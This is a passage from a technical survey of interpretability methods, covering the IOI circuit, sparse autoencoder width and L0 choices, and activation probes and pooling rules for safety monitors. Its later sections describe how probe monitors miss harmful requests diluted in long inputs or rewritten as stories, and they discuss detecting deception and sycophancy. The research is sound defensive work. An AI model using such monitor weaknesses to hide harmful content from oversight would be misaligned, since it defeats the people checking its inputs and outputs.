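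Wang and colleagues also argued, by analogy with model organisms in biology, that a detailed study of one task in one model should reveal phenomena that occur elsewhere. The evidence for this is mixed. In the three larger models that *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* compared, a different one of Wang's types of head mattered most in each. Ablating previous-token heads lowered IOI accuracy by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B and raised it by 6 in OLMo 1B. Wang's types of head were useful as a list of things to look for, but the circuit itself didn't generalize to these models.

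A method that scores well against Wang's circuit agrees with one analysis, which used mean ablation, left out the MLPs and doesn't explain most of the model's errors. A method that found the heads responsible for those errors would score lower for including heads outside the circuit, and more replications won't fix this.

The circuit is also widely known by now. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's types of attention head and how they work together, but credits Anthropic instead of Wang's team at Redwood Research and Berkeley. An AI agent that "discovers" this circuit may be remembering it, so we can't tell from this task whether the agent could analyse an unfamiliar model.

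IOI therefore works best as a first check. If a new method fails on it, the failure needs explaining, but a method that passes still needs testing on a less familiar task and, ideally, on a model whose mechanism is known. Researchers who use IOI can learn more from it with little extra work by scoring ABBA and BABA prompts separately, trying a second ablation and counting the model's errors as well as its successes.

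## Sparse autoencoder widths and sparsity levels

Most researchers work with the SAE widths and sparsity levels that a few large projects chose, because trying another width means training another SAE, whereas retesting a circuit with another ablation method takes only a few changed lines of code. The most familiar width, 16,384 features (usually written "16k"), appears in three of the main public releases.

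### What width and L0 control

For an activation h of dimension d, the encoder and decoder of an SAE of width M compute

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The function σ sets most of the M feature strengths in z to zero, and each column of the decoder matrix is one feature's direction. In the basic version, σ replaces negative values with zero, and training minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of the strengths. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature, and their penalty counts the features that exceed their thresholds. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs need no penalty because k fixes L0 directly, for each token in TopK and on average over a batch in BatchTopK.

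Width and L0 together determine how often the average feature is active. At an L0 of 50, it is active on one token in 330 with 16k features and one in 21,000 with a million, so wide SAEs have room for much rarer and more specific features. They also take more memory and compute, because an SAE with M features and input dimension d has about 2Md parameters. For Gemma-2-2B (d = 2,304), that is 75 million parameters at 16k features and 4.8 billion at a million, more than the language model has.

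Raising either setting improves reconstruction. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the error that remains at the end of training:

$$L(M,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln M - 0.042\ln k\,\ln M} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}.$$

The error is a fraction of what one would get by always guessing the average activation. The second term doesn't contain M, so widening the SAE can't remove it. Putting numbers into the formula gives:

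| Width | Error at L0 = 32 | Error at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

At a width of 131,072, quadrupling L0 reduces reconstruction error about as much as making the SAE 16 times as wide, so very different dictionaries can reach the same level of reconstruction. Reconstruction quality is also not enough to determine which dictionary is best. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each activation its own feature, but researchers would learn nothing from it.

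### Where the common widths come from

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared SAEs of several sizes in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), and Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet the following year. Gao and colleagues argued for wide SAEs because a model as broadly capable as GPT-4 probably represents a very large number of concepts, and an SAE would need a very large number of features to recover them.

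These SAEs for Claude and GPT-4 were of little use to outsiders, who couldn't run the models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, with more than 400 in the main release and over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels. Training them took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, so few groups could repeat the work with other settings. At one middle layer of each of the two smaller models, the team trained SAEs at every power-of-two width from 16k to 524k so that others could study the effect of width. The main text doesn't explain why 16k was the smallest width.

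He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, set SAE widths by expansion factor instead of choosing fixed numbers of features. Their SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B are 8 and 32 times as wide as the model's activations. They say that researchers need more than one size to study how features change with width and to find very rare features, but they give no reason for choosing 8 and 32 where they introduce those factors.

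Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs for *SAEBench* to compare seven architectures on eight measures. They used three widths (4k, 16k and 65k), which let them see whether each architecture improved with size. They don't explain in the main text why they chose these widths.

| Release | Models | Widths at every layer | Other widths, at selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
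| Templeton's SAEs | Claude 3 Sonnet | none | 1M, 4M, 34M |
| Gao's SAEs | GPT-4 | none | 131k, 1M, 16M |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 16k, 65k | 32k, 131k, 262k, 524k, 1M |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 16k, 131k | 32k, 65k, 262k, 524k, 1M |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 32k, 131k | none |
| SAEBench | Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M | none | 4k, 16k, 65k |
| Gemma Scope 2 | five Gemma 3 models | 16k, 262k | 65k, 1M |

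The last row comes from *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which used the same widths for models with 270 million and 27 billion parameters. The first Gemma Scope offered only 131k for its 27-billion-parameter model, so 16k has since spread to larger models. The main text again gives no reason for choosing 16k.

Other work has stayed close to these sizes. The instruction file for coding agents described earlier uses an expansion factor of 8, as Llama Scope does for its smaller SAEs. The L0 experiments discussed below used 32,768 features, which is 14 times the dimension of Gemma-2-2B and 16 times that of Llama-3.2-1B. A later audit of SAEBench used a Gemma Scope SAE with 65k features at layer 12 and called it "canonical".

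Reusing a width keeps results comparable and avoids relabelling the features. But researchers who download a 16k SAE can usually give no reason for its width except that the SAE was available.

### The same label in different models

A width of "16k" (16,384 features) is a different expansion factor in each model, because the models' activations differ in dimension. The table gives that factor for each model and the width that an eightfold expansion would require.

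| Model | Dimension | Expansion factor at 16,384 features | Width at an expansion factor of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 21.3 | 6,144 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 7.1 | 18,432 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 4.6 | 28,672 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 4.0 | 32,768 |

A 16k SAE is large for GPT-2 small but rather small for Llama-3.1-8B. If the larger model's features look broader, the cause could be the model or the relatively smaller dictionary. Keeping the expansion factor constant would avoid this mismatch, but there is no strong reason to think the number of concepts in a model grows in proportion to its dimension. Gao and colleagues found only that larger models in the GPT-4 family need wider SAEs to reach the same error at the same L0. This is evidence against using one width for models of every size, but it doesn't support any particular expansion factor.

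An SAE's width can also overstate how many working features it has, because some features never activate. According to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of the 34 million features in Templeton's largest SAE were alive. In their own 16-million-feature SAE, 7% were dead, which left about 15 million working features, more than Templeton's SAE had at about twice the width.

Training time complicates comparisons between widths too. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as the width to the power of 0.6 in GPT-2 small. By that rule, an SAE 16 times as wide needs 5.3 times as many tokens. Lieberum and colleagues trained their 16k SAEs on 4 billion tokens, most wider ones on 8 billion and the million-feature ones on 16 billion. Karvonen and colleagues used the same amount of data for every width, so their 65k SAEs may have been further from convergence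 than their 4k ones.

### Feature splitting and the hope for true features

In early work on SAEs, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough SAE might find the model's "true features", the units in which the model represents things. If so, researchers could choose a width by widening the SAE until it had found them all.

Bricken and colleagues also found that one feature can become several in a wider SAE, which they called feature splitting. One of their SAEs had a single feature for text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. A wider SAE had three, which responded to letters, to digits and to encoded ordinary text. A narrow SAE can also lack features that a wider one has. Templeton and colleagues found features for individual chemical elements that had no counterpart in their smaller SAE. This is a bigger problem than splitting, which on its own would only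 make a narrow SAE give a coarser version of the same picture.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the idea of true features more systematically. They reasoned that such features must form a complete list and must not break down into simpler ones. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, using the learning rate and L1 coefficient from Bloom's recipe for that model.

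"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by adding features from a wider SAE to a narrower one, a method called stitching. If a feature carries information that the narrow SAE lacks, adding it should reduce the reconstruction error. If the narrow SAE already covers that information, it is counted twice and the error rises. Testing every combination would take too long, so the features were sorted by the cosine similarity between decoder directions. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the narrow SAE tended to reduce the error and were called novel. The remaining features could be swapped with their closest matches in the narrow SAE.

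Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no closely similar feature among the 768 in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On tokens where this feature was active, the smallest SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, while the second-smallest SAE's error was only 0.29 higher. The smallest SAE largely failed to capture "make sure", rather than representing it coarsely.

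Error fell with every doubling of width, by 0.50 at the first and 0.07 at the last, so these results don't show a width at which the dictionary became complete.

Wide SAEs have a different problem, which Leask and colleagues explain with coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features, with two active at a time, can describe any coloured shape. An SAE with room for nine could instead give each combination its own feature, such as "blue square", and activate only one. The nine-feature SAE is sparser but doesn't represent colour and shape separately.

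The usual training objective favours combining features into one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions and each has strength 1, the L1 penalty for using both is 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activation at strength √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. A wider dictionary gives the SAE more room for these combined features.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-feature SAE. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four to describe each direction. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

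The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the components leave out a good deal of each feature. Some are also odd, such as the Californian cities component in the feature for the Android operating system. A sparse description of a feature doesn't prove that the model builds it that way. The stronger evidence is that the components closely resembled the features of an ordinary 3,072-feature SAE trained directly on the model's activations. Many features in the wide SAE therefore look like combinations of those in a narrow one.

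If a narrow SAE misses things and a wide one merges them, no width gives a complete list of simple features. Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several widths and choose the one that suits their task. They don't offer a rule for choosing, and they tested only two language models and no SAEs as wide as Templeton's. Their result means that researchers can't defend a default width by saying it has found the real features, though the default may still be good enough for a given purpose.

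### Setting L0 too low or too high

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that some L0 values are wrong, although researchers have usually treated the choice as a matter of preference that trades accuracy against simplicity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso created artificial activations by adding up known features, so they could check what an SAE had learned. One experiment used 50 true features, with an average of 11 active at a time.

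An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the true features. With an L0 of 18, many features were still correct but others were mixtures, and with an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture. Features that often occur together were mixed with a positive sign, and features that rarely do were mixed with a negative sign. In a language model, this could give a feature for French poetry a meaningless negative Harry Potter component.

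A smaller case shows why training produces these mixtures. Suppose feature A occurs alone on 40% of inputs, A and B occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Each has strength 1, and the SAE may use only one direction per input. If it uses the pure direction for A, it reconstructs the first group perfectly but misses B in the second, for an average squared error of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If it uses a direction that mixes A and B in the proportions 0.6 to 0.4, the errors in the two groups are 0.31 and 0.08, and the average falls to 0.15. Training therefore favours the mixed direction, even though it describes the data less accurately.

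The same thing happened with 50 features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE the researchers built from the true features. Papers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and at low L0 an SAE with the correct features would look worse on such a plot than one with the wrong features.

The order of L0 settings during training also mattered. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started with an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the SAE still found the true features. When they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many features stayed wrong.

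Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so they looked for indirect signs. If many SAE features contain pieces of the same concepts, their decoder directions should resemble one another. The first sign is therefore the average similarity between all pairs of directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(w_i, w_j)\big|.$$

The second is how well a classifier can recognise known concepts from a handful of SAE features, across more than 100 tasks. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, performance peaked at an L0 of around 200, just above the point where c_dec began to climb steeply. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers put the right L0 at 200 to 250. They also surveyed public SAEs and found that most had an L0 below 100.

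They admit that c_dec is better at ruling out L0 values that are far too low than at picking an exact one. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, c_dec was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values. An L0 of 750 even seemed too high for some features and too low for others. A "correct" L0 has a clear meaning only in the artificial data, where true features exist by construction. If Leask and colleagues are right that real SAEs don't converge on one set of features, the estimate of 200 to 250 is best read as the range that works for recognising concepts.

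The best L0 also depends on the width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated the experiment with SAEs that had only 25 features for the 50 true ones. The best such an SAE can do is learn the 25 most frequent features, of which 7.6 are active on average. Its features were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6 instead of 11, though some mixing remained because the SAE was too narrow. If this carries over to language models, the same L0 can't be best for two very different widths. McDougall and colleagues use L0 targets of 10 and 100 for both their 16k and their 262k SAEs at every layer, so in a comparison at the same target, one width may be closer to its best L0 than the other.

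Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing new methods at low L0 values, from 20 to 200, because, they say, earlier work found the most interpretable features in this range. That makes sense for someone who wants to read features one by one, but a researcher who follows the recommendation will stop searching near the L0 values where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best performance at recognising concepts.

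### Different measures favour different settings

Karvonen and colleagues tested L0 values up to 1,000 as well as three widths. Their results depend heavily on the measure.

| Measure | Wider SAE | Higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Better | Better |
| How well a language model can explain features | Better | Often worse |
| Feature absorption | Worse for most designs | Better |
| Removing an unwanted correlation | Worse for most designs | Best at moderate values |
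| Recognising a concept from a few features | Little difference | Little difference, sometimes best at moderate values |

Feature absorption is a side effect of sparsity. An SAE may have one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the S direction into the "short" feature. The S feature then doesn't activate on "short", and someone who uses it to find words starting with S will miss some.

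The Matryoshka SAE largely avoids the drawbacks of width. During training, the first part of its dictionary has to reconstruct the activation on its own, and so does each larger part, up to the full width. The early features therefore have to stay general, regardless of what the later ones represent. McDougall and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs this way, so a 16k SAE from that release differs from a 16k SAE in the first release in its training method as well as its underlying model.

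The best width can also depend on the layer. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported in a blog post on the first version of *SAEBench* that wider SAEs were strictly worse at recognising concepts at layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, but results at layer 19 were mixed.

On other measures, neither setting made much difference. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores for recognising concepts fell in a narrow range across designs, widths and sparsity levels, although every SAE clearly beat a baseline that used single coordinates of the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues found that higher L0 and greater width improved reconstruction in Gemma 3 1B but had little effect on how well a language model could explain the features.

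These flat results may mean that the setting doesn't matter for that use, or that the measure is too crude to detect the difference. Reconstruction scores can easily be too crude. A common score measures how much of the model's performance survives when the SAE's output replaces the real activation, with zero ablation as the bottom of the scale. Setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor SAE scores well, which makes the differences between SAEs look small. Scores for the GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained rose only from 97.1% at 12,288 features to 98.0% at 98,304. Gao and colleagues report that their largest SAE scored 98.2%, yet it reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

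Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of the measures in SAEBench. One test ran each measure five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. On the measure of how well a single feature identifies a concept, two SAEs must differ in accuracy by 0.035 for one run of each to reliably separate them. On a newer version that uses 113 datasets instead of five, a difference of 0.004 is enough. A narrow range of scores on the older version is therefore weak evidence that width doesn't matter. The L0 experiments used the larger collection of tasks, which makes their peak more credible.

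Two other measures did worse. Both switch off a set of SAE features and check the effect on classifiers trained on the model's activations. When Chanin switched off 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that training made the SAEs worse. One of the two, the score for removing an unwanted correlation, fell for two of four SAEs even with the usual 10 features. So the finding that wider SAEs are worse at this task deserves less weight than it seemed to in 2025. The finding about absorption isn't affected, because the audit didn't cover that measure.

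Chanin also tested whether different measures rank SAEs similarly. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for four SAEs that differed greatly in design and sparsity. For four closely related SAEs it was 0.08, so using a different measure would often have changed which SAE ranked best. None of these comparisons varied the width, but SAEs with 16k and 32k features are also similar, so a single score from a single run is unlikely to show which is better.

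### When a default width is safe

Whether a width of 16k is good enough depends on what a researcher wants to conclude. Someone who uses SAE features as inputs to a probe for a known concept needs only some features that track the concept. The best evidence suggests that L0 matters more for this than width. The researcher can also check the probe's accuracy on new examples, where a poor width would lower the score rather than produce a false discovery.

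Claims about what a model doesn't represent are much riskier. A researcher who searched the 768-feature SAE for "make sure" would find nothing and might conclude that GPT-2 small doesn't represent the phrase, though an SAE twice as wide has a feature for it. Counting features has the same weakness, because whether base64 gets one feature or three depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

How much SAE width matters for an intervention depends on how many features are switched off. Suppose a 16k SAE has one feature for a concept, while a 65k SAE splits it into four that each cover a quarter of the cases. Switching off the most relevant feature removes the concept in the first SAE but only a quarter of its cases in the second. Switching off the top ten removes it in both. Width therefore matters a lot to someone who inspects a few features by hand, and much less to someone who can remove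 many at once, provided the extra features don't carry anything else of value.

Steering with one feature depends more on L0. If the feature mixes several concepts, adding it to the activations pushes the model towards all of them at once, perhaps in combinations that never occur in real text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this explains some of the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, but they didn't test this with steering experiments.

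When width matters, repeating the analysis at a second width often takes little work. Researchers can download autoencoders in seven widths for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B or layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For most other layers, the available widths are 16k and either 65k or 131k. Comparing two widths can't identify the best one, but it can show that a feature missing from the smaller dictionary is present in the larger one.

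## Probe types and how token activations are combined

Most probes read a model's activations directly, without an SAE. The usual probe is linear, and the rule for combining token activations often comes from an earlier paper. These defaults should be among the easiest to test, because a researcher who has stored the activations can fit another kind of probe to them without running the model again. Yet Bajwa and Poesio (2026) observe in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that studies tend to look at one behaviour, one way of fitting the probe or one way of combining tokens.

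### Four kinds of probe

A linear probe gives an activation h the score s = w·h + b. Logistic regression chooses w and b by minimising

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i\log\sigma(s_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-\sigma(s_i))\big] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where yᵢ is 1 if example i has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The sum penalises confident mistakes most heavily. The last term keeps w short, which makes the probe less likely to rely on accidents of the training examples.

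A difference-in-means probe needs no such fitting, because its direction is simply

$$w = \mu_+ - \mu_-,$$

the gap between the two class averages. This ignores how much activations vary within each class. Suppose an activation has two independent, normally distributed coordinates, and the class averages differ by 1 in both. Within each class, the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second a standard deviation of 5. The difference in means weights the two equally, so the noisy coordinate swamps the useful one, and the probe ranks a positive example above a negative one only 61% of the time. Linear discriminant analysis divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 4 and 0.04, and is right 92% of the time. With plenty of data, logistic regression finds the same direction.

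An MLP probe is a small neural network,

$$s = w_2\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It can detect combinations that no single direction captures, such as a property that holds when exactly one of two features is present.

An attention probe reads a whole text at once. For activations h₁ to hₙ, it computes

$$a_t = \frac{\exp(q\cdot h_t)}{\sum_{u}\exp(q\cdot h_u)}, \qquad s = \sum_{t} a_t\,(v\cdot h_t).$$

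Training fits both vectors. The vector q decides how much each token counts, and v decides what it counts for.

### From many tokens to one score

The other probes score one activation at a time, so a researcher has to combine (or "pool") the scores of a text's tokens. The three common rules are

$$s_{\text{last}} = s_n, \qquad s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} s_t, \qquad s_{\text{max}} = \max_t s_t.$$

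A fourth rule takes the average over every run of, say, ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest.

Suppose a monitor flags any text that scores above 0. Its probe gives 20 to one token in a harmful request and −1 to every other token. For the attention probe, suppose also that q·h is 8 at the harmful token and 0 elsewhere. The table shows what happens as the amount of harmless text around that token increases.

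| Length of text | Mean | Maximum | Attention | Highest ten-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1.1 | 20 | 19.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.98 | 20 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| 900,000 tokens | −1.00 | 20 | −0.93 | 1.1 |

At 1,000 tokens, the mean is only 0.02 above the score of an entirely harmless text, and ordinary variation between texts would hide a gap that small. Attention weighting works on longer texts, but at 900,000 tokens the small weights on harmless tokens add up, and the harmful token gets only 0.3% of the total weight. The last token would score −1 at every length, unless the harmful token came last or the model's own attention had carried information about it to the last token.

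Taking the maximum never misses the harmful token, but it produces false alarms. If one harmless token in a million scores above 0 by chance, a ten-token text has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, and a text of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. Averaging over ten tokens gives some protection, because a stray token that scores 5 among nine that score −1 raises the average only to −0.4, still below 0.

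### Where the linear default came from

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a linear classifier on the activations at each layer of image-recognition networks. These networks end in a linear classifier, so their earlier layers have to make the image classes linearly separable. Alain and Bengio wanted to measure how linearly separable the classes were at each layer, so a linear probe was the right tool. They found that the classes became easier to separate with depth.

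Language researchers used probes to test whether a model represents grammar. But a probe can learn grammar from its own training labels, so it could score well even if the model doesn't represent it. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task to test for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe to predict it. The model can't represent these arbitrary labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word gets which. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 90% on the control task would have a selectivity of 7 points.

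On ELMo, a language model that predates today's transformers, linear and MLP probes identified parts of speech about equally well, but the linear probes were much more selective. Hewitt and Liang found that some kinds of regularisation, though not the popular dropout method, made MLP probes more selective too, and they did not conclude that probes must be linear. The control could also change which layer looked better. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate, but those on its second layer were substantially more selective.

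Marks and Tegmark reported that true and false statements separate along a direction in larger models, which gave researchers another argument for linear probes. They also used the difference in means, until then mainly a steering vector, as a classifier. According to Bajwa and Poesio's summary, this classifier was less accurate than logistic regression on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and about as accurate on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

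### Three arguments for linear probes

By now, three different arguments support the default, and researchers can easily slide from one to another.

A linear probe can learn a lot by itself in a space with thousands of dimensions, which undermines the argument that it is too simple to learn the task and so its success must be due to the model. With activations of 4,096 numbers, it can fit any labels to almost any set of 4,097 examples. Bajwa and Poesio built their deception probes from 306 facts, each in an honest and a deceptive version, so a linear probe could have fitted random labels on all of them. Testing on new examples guards against memorising but not against shortcuts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. One probe classified a question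 about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they deleted the word "emergency".

The simplicity argument also matters only when the goal is to learn what the model represents. For a monitor that has to catch dangerous requests, it makes no difference whether the model or the probe computes the feature that identifies them.

A second argument for linear probes is that models encode concepts as directions. High accuracy doesn't establish this, since a direction can separate the examples in a dataset even if the model doesn't store or use the concept that way. Comparisons between linear and nonlinear probes are also hard to interpret. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) trained both kinds to predict whether a separate safety model would label a response unsafe.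 Averaged over six language models, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.965 on one dataset and 0.886 on another, against 0.925 and 0.835 for an MLP with 64 hidden units. An MLP can reproduce any linear probe exactly, so its lower scores can't be due to a limit on what it can represent. It probably scored lower because 600 training examples were too few to fit it well. The result supports using a linear probe on a small dataset but provides little evidence about how the models encode safety.

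McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model needs about 140 billion operations per token to judge a text. A linear probe with mean pooling needs 8,192 and an attention probe 16,384, provided that the monitored model is already running and its activations take no extra compute. Even the attention probe therefore uses less than one eight-millionth of the Llama monitor's compute. Saving compute is a strong reason to use probes, but hardly a reason to choose a linear probe over an attention probe. The training data is more often the main burden, because of the labels or memory it requires.

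### SAE features instead of raw activations

A probe can also take SAE features as its input, which might let it learn from fewer or messier examples. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification datasets. They looked at conditions where SAEs ought to help: few examples, unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. They used logistic regression and several other standard classifiers on the plain activations.

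SAE probes won on some datasets, but that is to be expected when anyone compares many methods on many datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether a researcher who uses validation examples to choose the best method for each dataset does better with SAE probes among the options. They could not find a way of adding SAE probes that consistently improved results.

Kantamneni and colleagues were nearly misled by a comparison in which only the SAE probes pooled activations across all the tokens of a text. The SAE probes looked promising, but so did plain probes once they could pool too. The attention probe, which the researchers introduced as part of this fairer baseline, later became a popular monitor. Their results are little evidence against using SAEs to find unlabelled concepts, because every dataset they used had labels.

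### Where in the text the evidence sits

McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling rules on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the probes on synthetic prompts from GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes, conversations with an assistant and requests to use software tools. Attention, the mean and a "softmax" rule that gives high-scoring tokens more weight did best. Using the last token did consistently badly. The maximum and the highest 40-token average came close to the best rules only on a set of medical dialogues, perhaps because particular words were enough to identify those cases.

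McKenzie and colleagues continued with the attention probe because it had the highest average AUROC on their development data, above 0.95. Its lead over softmax and the mean was small, and softmax came out slightly ahead on the test data. The mean did best of the three when training data was scarce. These results support using all the tokens more strongly than they support any one way of weighting them, although later studies cite the paper for attention pooling.

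Attention can also go wrong in a way that fixed rules can't. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about a signal jammer for "research purposes". The vector v gave "jammer" a high score, but q put most of the weight on "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the request as low-stakes.

Bajwa and Poesio used the same training data with a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and also tested deception and sycophancy. They tried logistic regression and difference in means, each with last-token and mean pooling, as well as an attention probe. For high-stakes conversations, the three probes that used every token did best on new data: logistic regression with mean pooling (AUROC 0.774), attention (0.755) and difference in means with mean pooling (0.737). Both last-token probes scored about 0.69.

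For sycophancy, this order was reversed. In a typical example, a user claims that Bishkek is in Germany, and the assistant either agrees or says that it is in Kyrgyzstan. The two replies are identical up to the country, so averaging over the reply dilutes the signal from the one word that differs. A difference-in-means probe on the last token did best on new data, scoring 0.879, and both mean-pooled probes came last. The attention probe scored close to the best probes because it could learn which tokens to weight. In one reply, it put 38% of its weight on the repeated answer. Bajwa and Poesio did not separately test sycophantic agreement against honest agreement, and they warn that the probes may partly detect any agreement with the user.

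Researchers also choose which tokens to average, a choice that a reader could easily miss. In the high-stakes training data, 53% of the tokens were chat-template formatting markers that were the same in both classes. Bajwa and Poesio left these markers out because they diluted the signal. Researchers who report "mean pooling" in two different studies may therefore be averaging over quite different sets of tokens.

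Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared pooling rules for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. Reading the last token gave AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.983. Mean pooling was 0.007 to 0.016 worse for truthfulness and 0.006 to 0.015 better for sentiment, though the sentiment gains weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Sentiment in a review is spread over many words, which would explain why averaging does no harm there.

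Taking the maximum was worse in all six cases, by 0.04 to 0.10. But Sadeghi and Becker computed the direction from last tokens and applied it to every token, even though activations at other tokens have different averages and spreads. They point out that a direction fitted to all the tokens might do better, so the result is evidence against combining a last-token direction with the maximum, not against the maximum itself.

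### Inputs much longer than the training data

All of these texts were short. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) needed probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that could detect requests for help with cyberattacks, even among whole repositories of code. They trained the probes on short inputs and tested them on long ones. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For each kind of probe, they trained 100 versions from different random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data.

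| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

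The overall error covers nine test sets and weights false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

The pattern closely matches the worked example. The mean misses nearly everything, the maximum raises too many false alarms, and short windows largely avoid both problems. The paper says in one place that ordinary attention probes flag too much on long inputs, but the one tested flagged no harmless long inputs and missed most of the attacks. Part of the failure may also come from the cut-off, which Kramár and colleagues set using short texts. A cut-off that changed with length might catch some of the missed attacks, though the worked example suggests that the margin would be small.

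Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. This is the only case where the options differ much in cost. Kramár and colleagues got almost the same result from short training texts by using a better pooling rule.

Probe design affected error more than the random seed did. The median seed of the best design had an error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the mean-pooled linear probe. Choosing the best of 100 seeds instead of the median typically lowered error by about 0.3 percentage points. Several of the better designs also pass each activation through a small MLP before pooling, so the gap can't be attributed to pooling alone.

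This evidence doesn't justify using windowed attention by default for short texts. Kramár and colleagues found that ordinary attention probes did very well on public datasets where the training and test texts were alike. No design performed best in every test. The windowed probe they selected missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, twice the share that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when they simply asked it to classify the input.

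### Few examples, unequal classes and overconfidence

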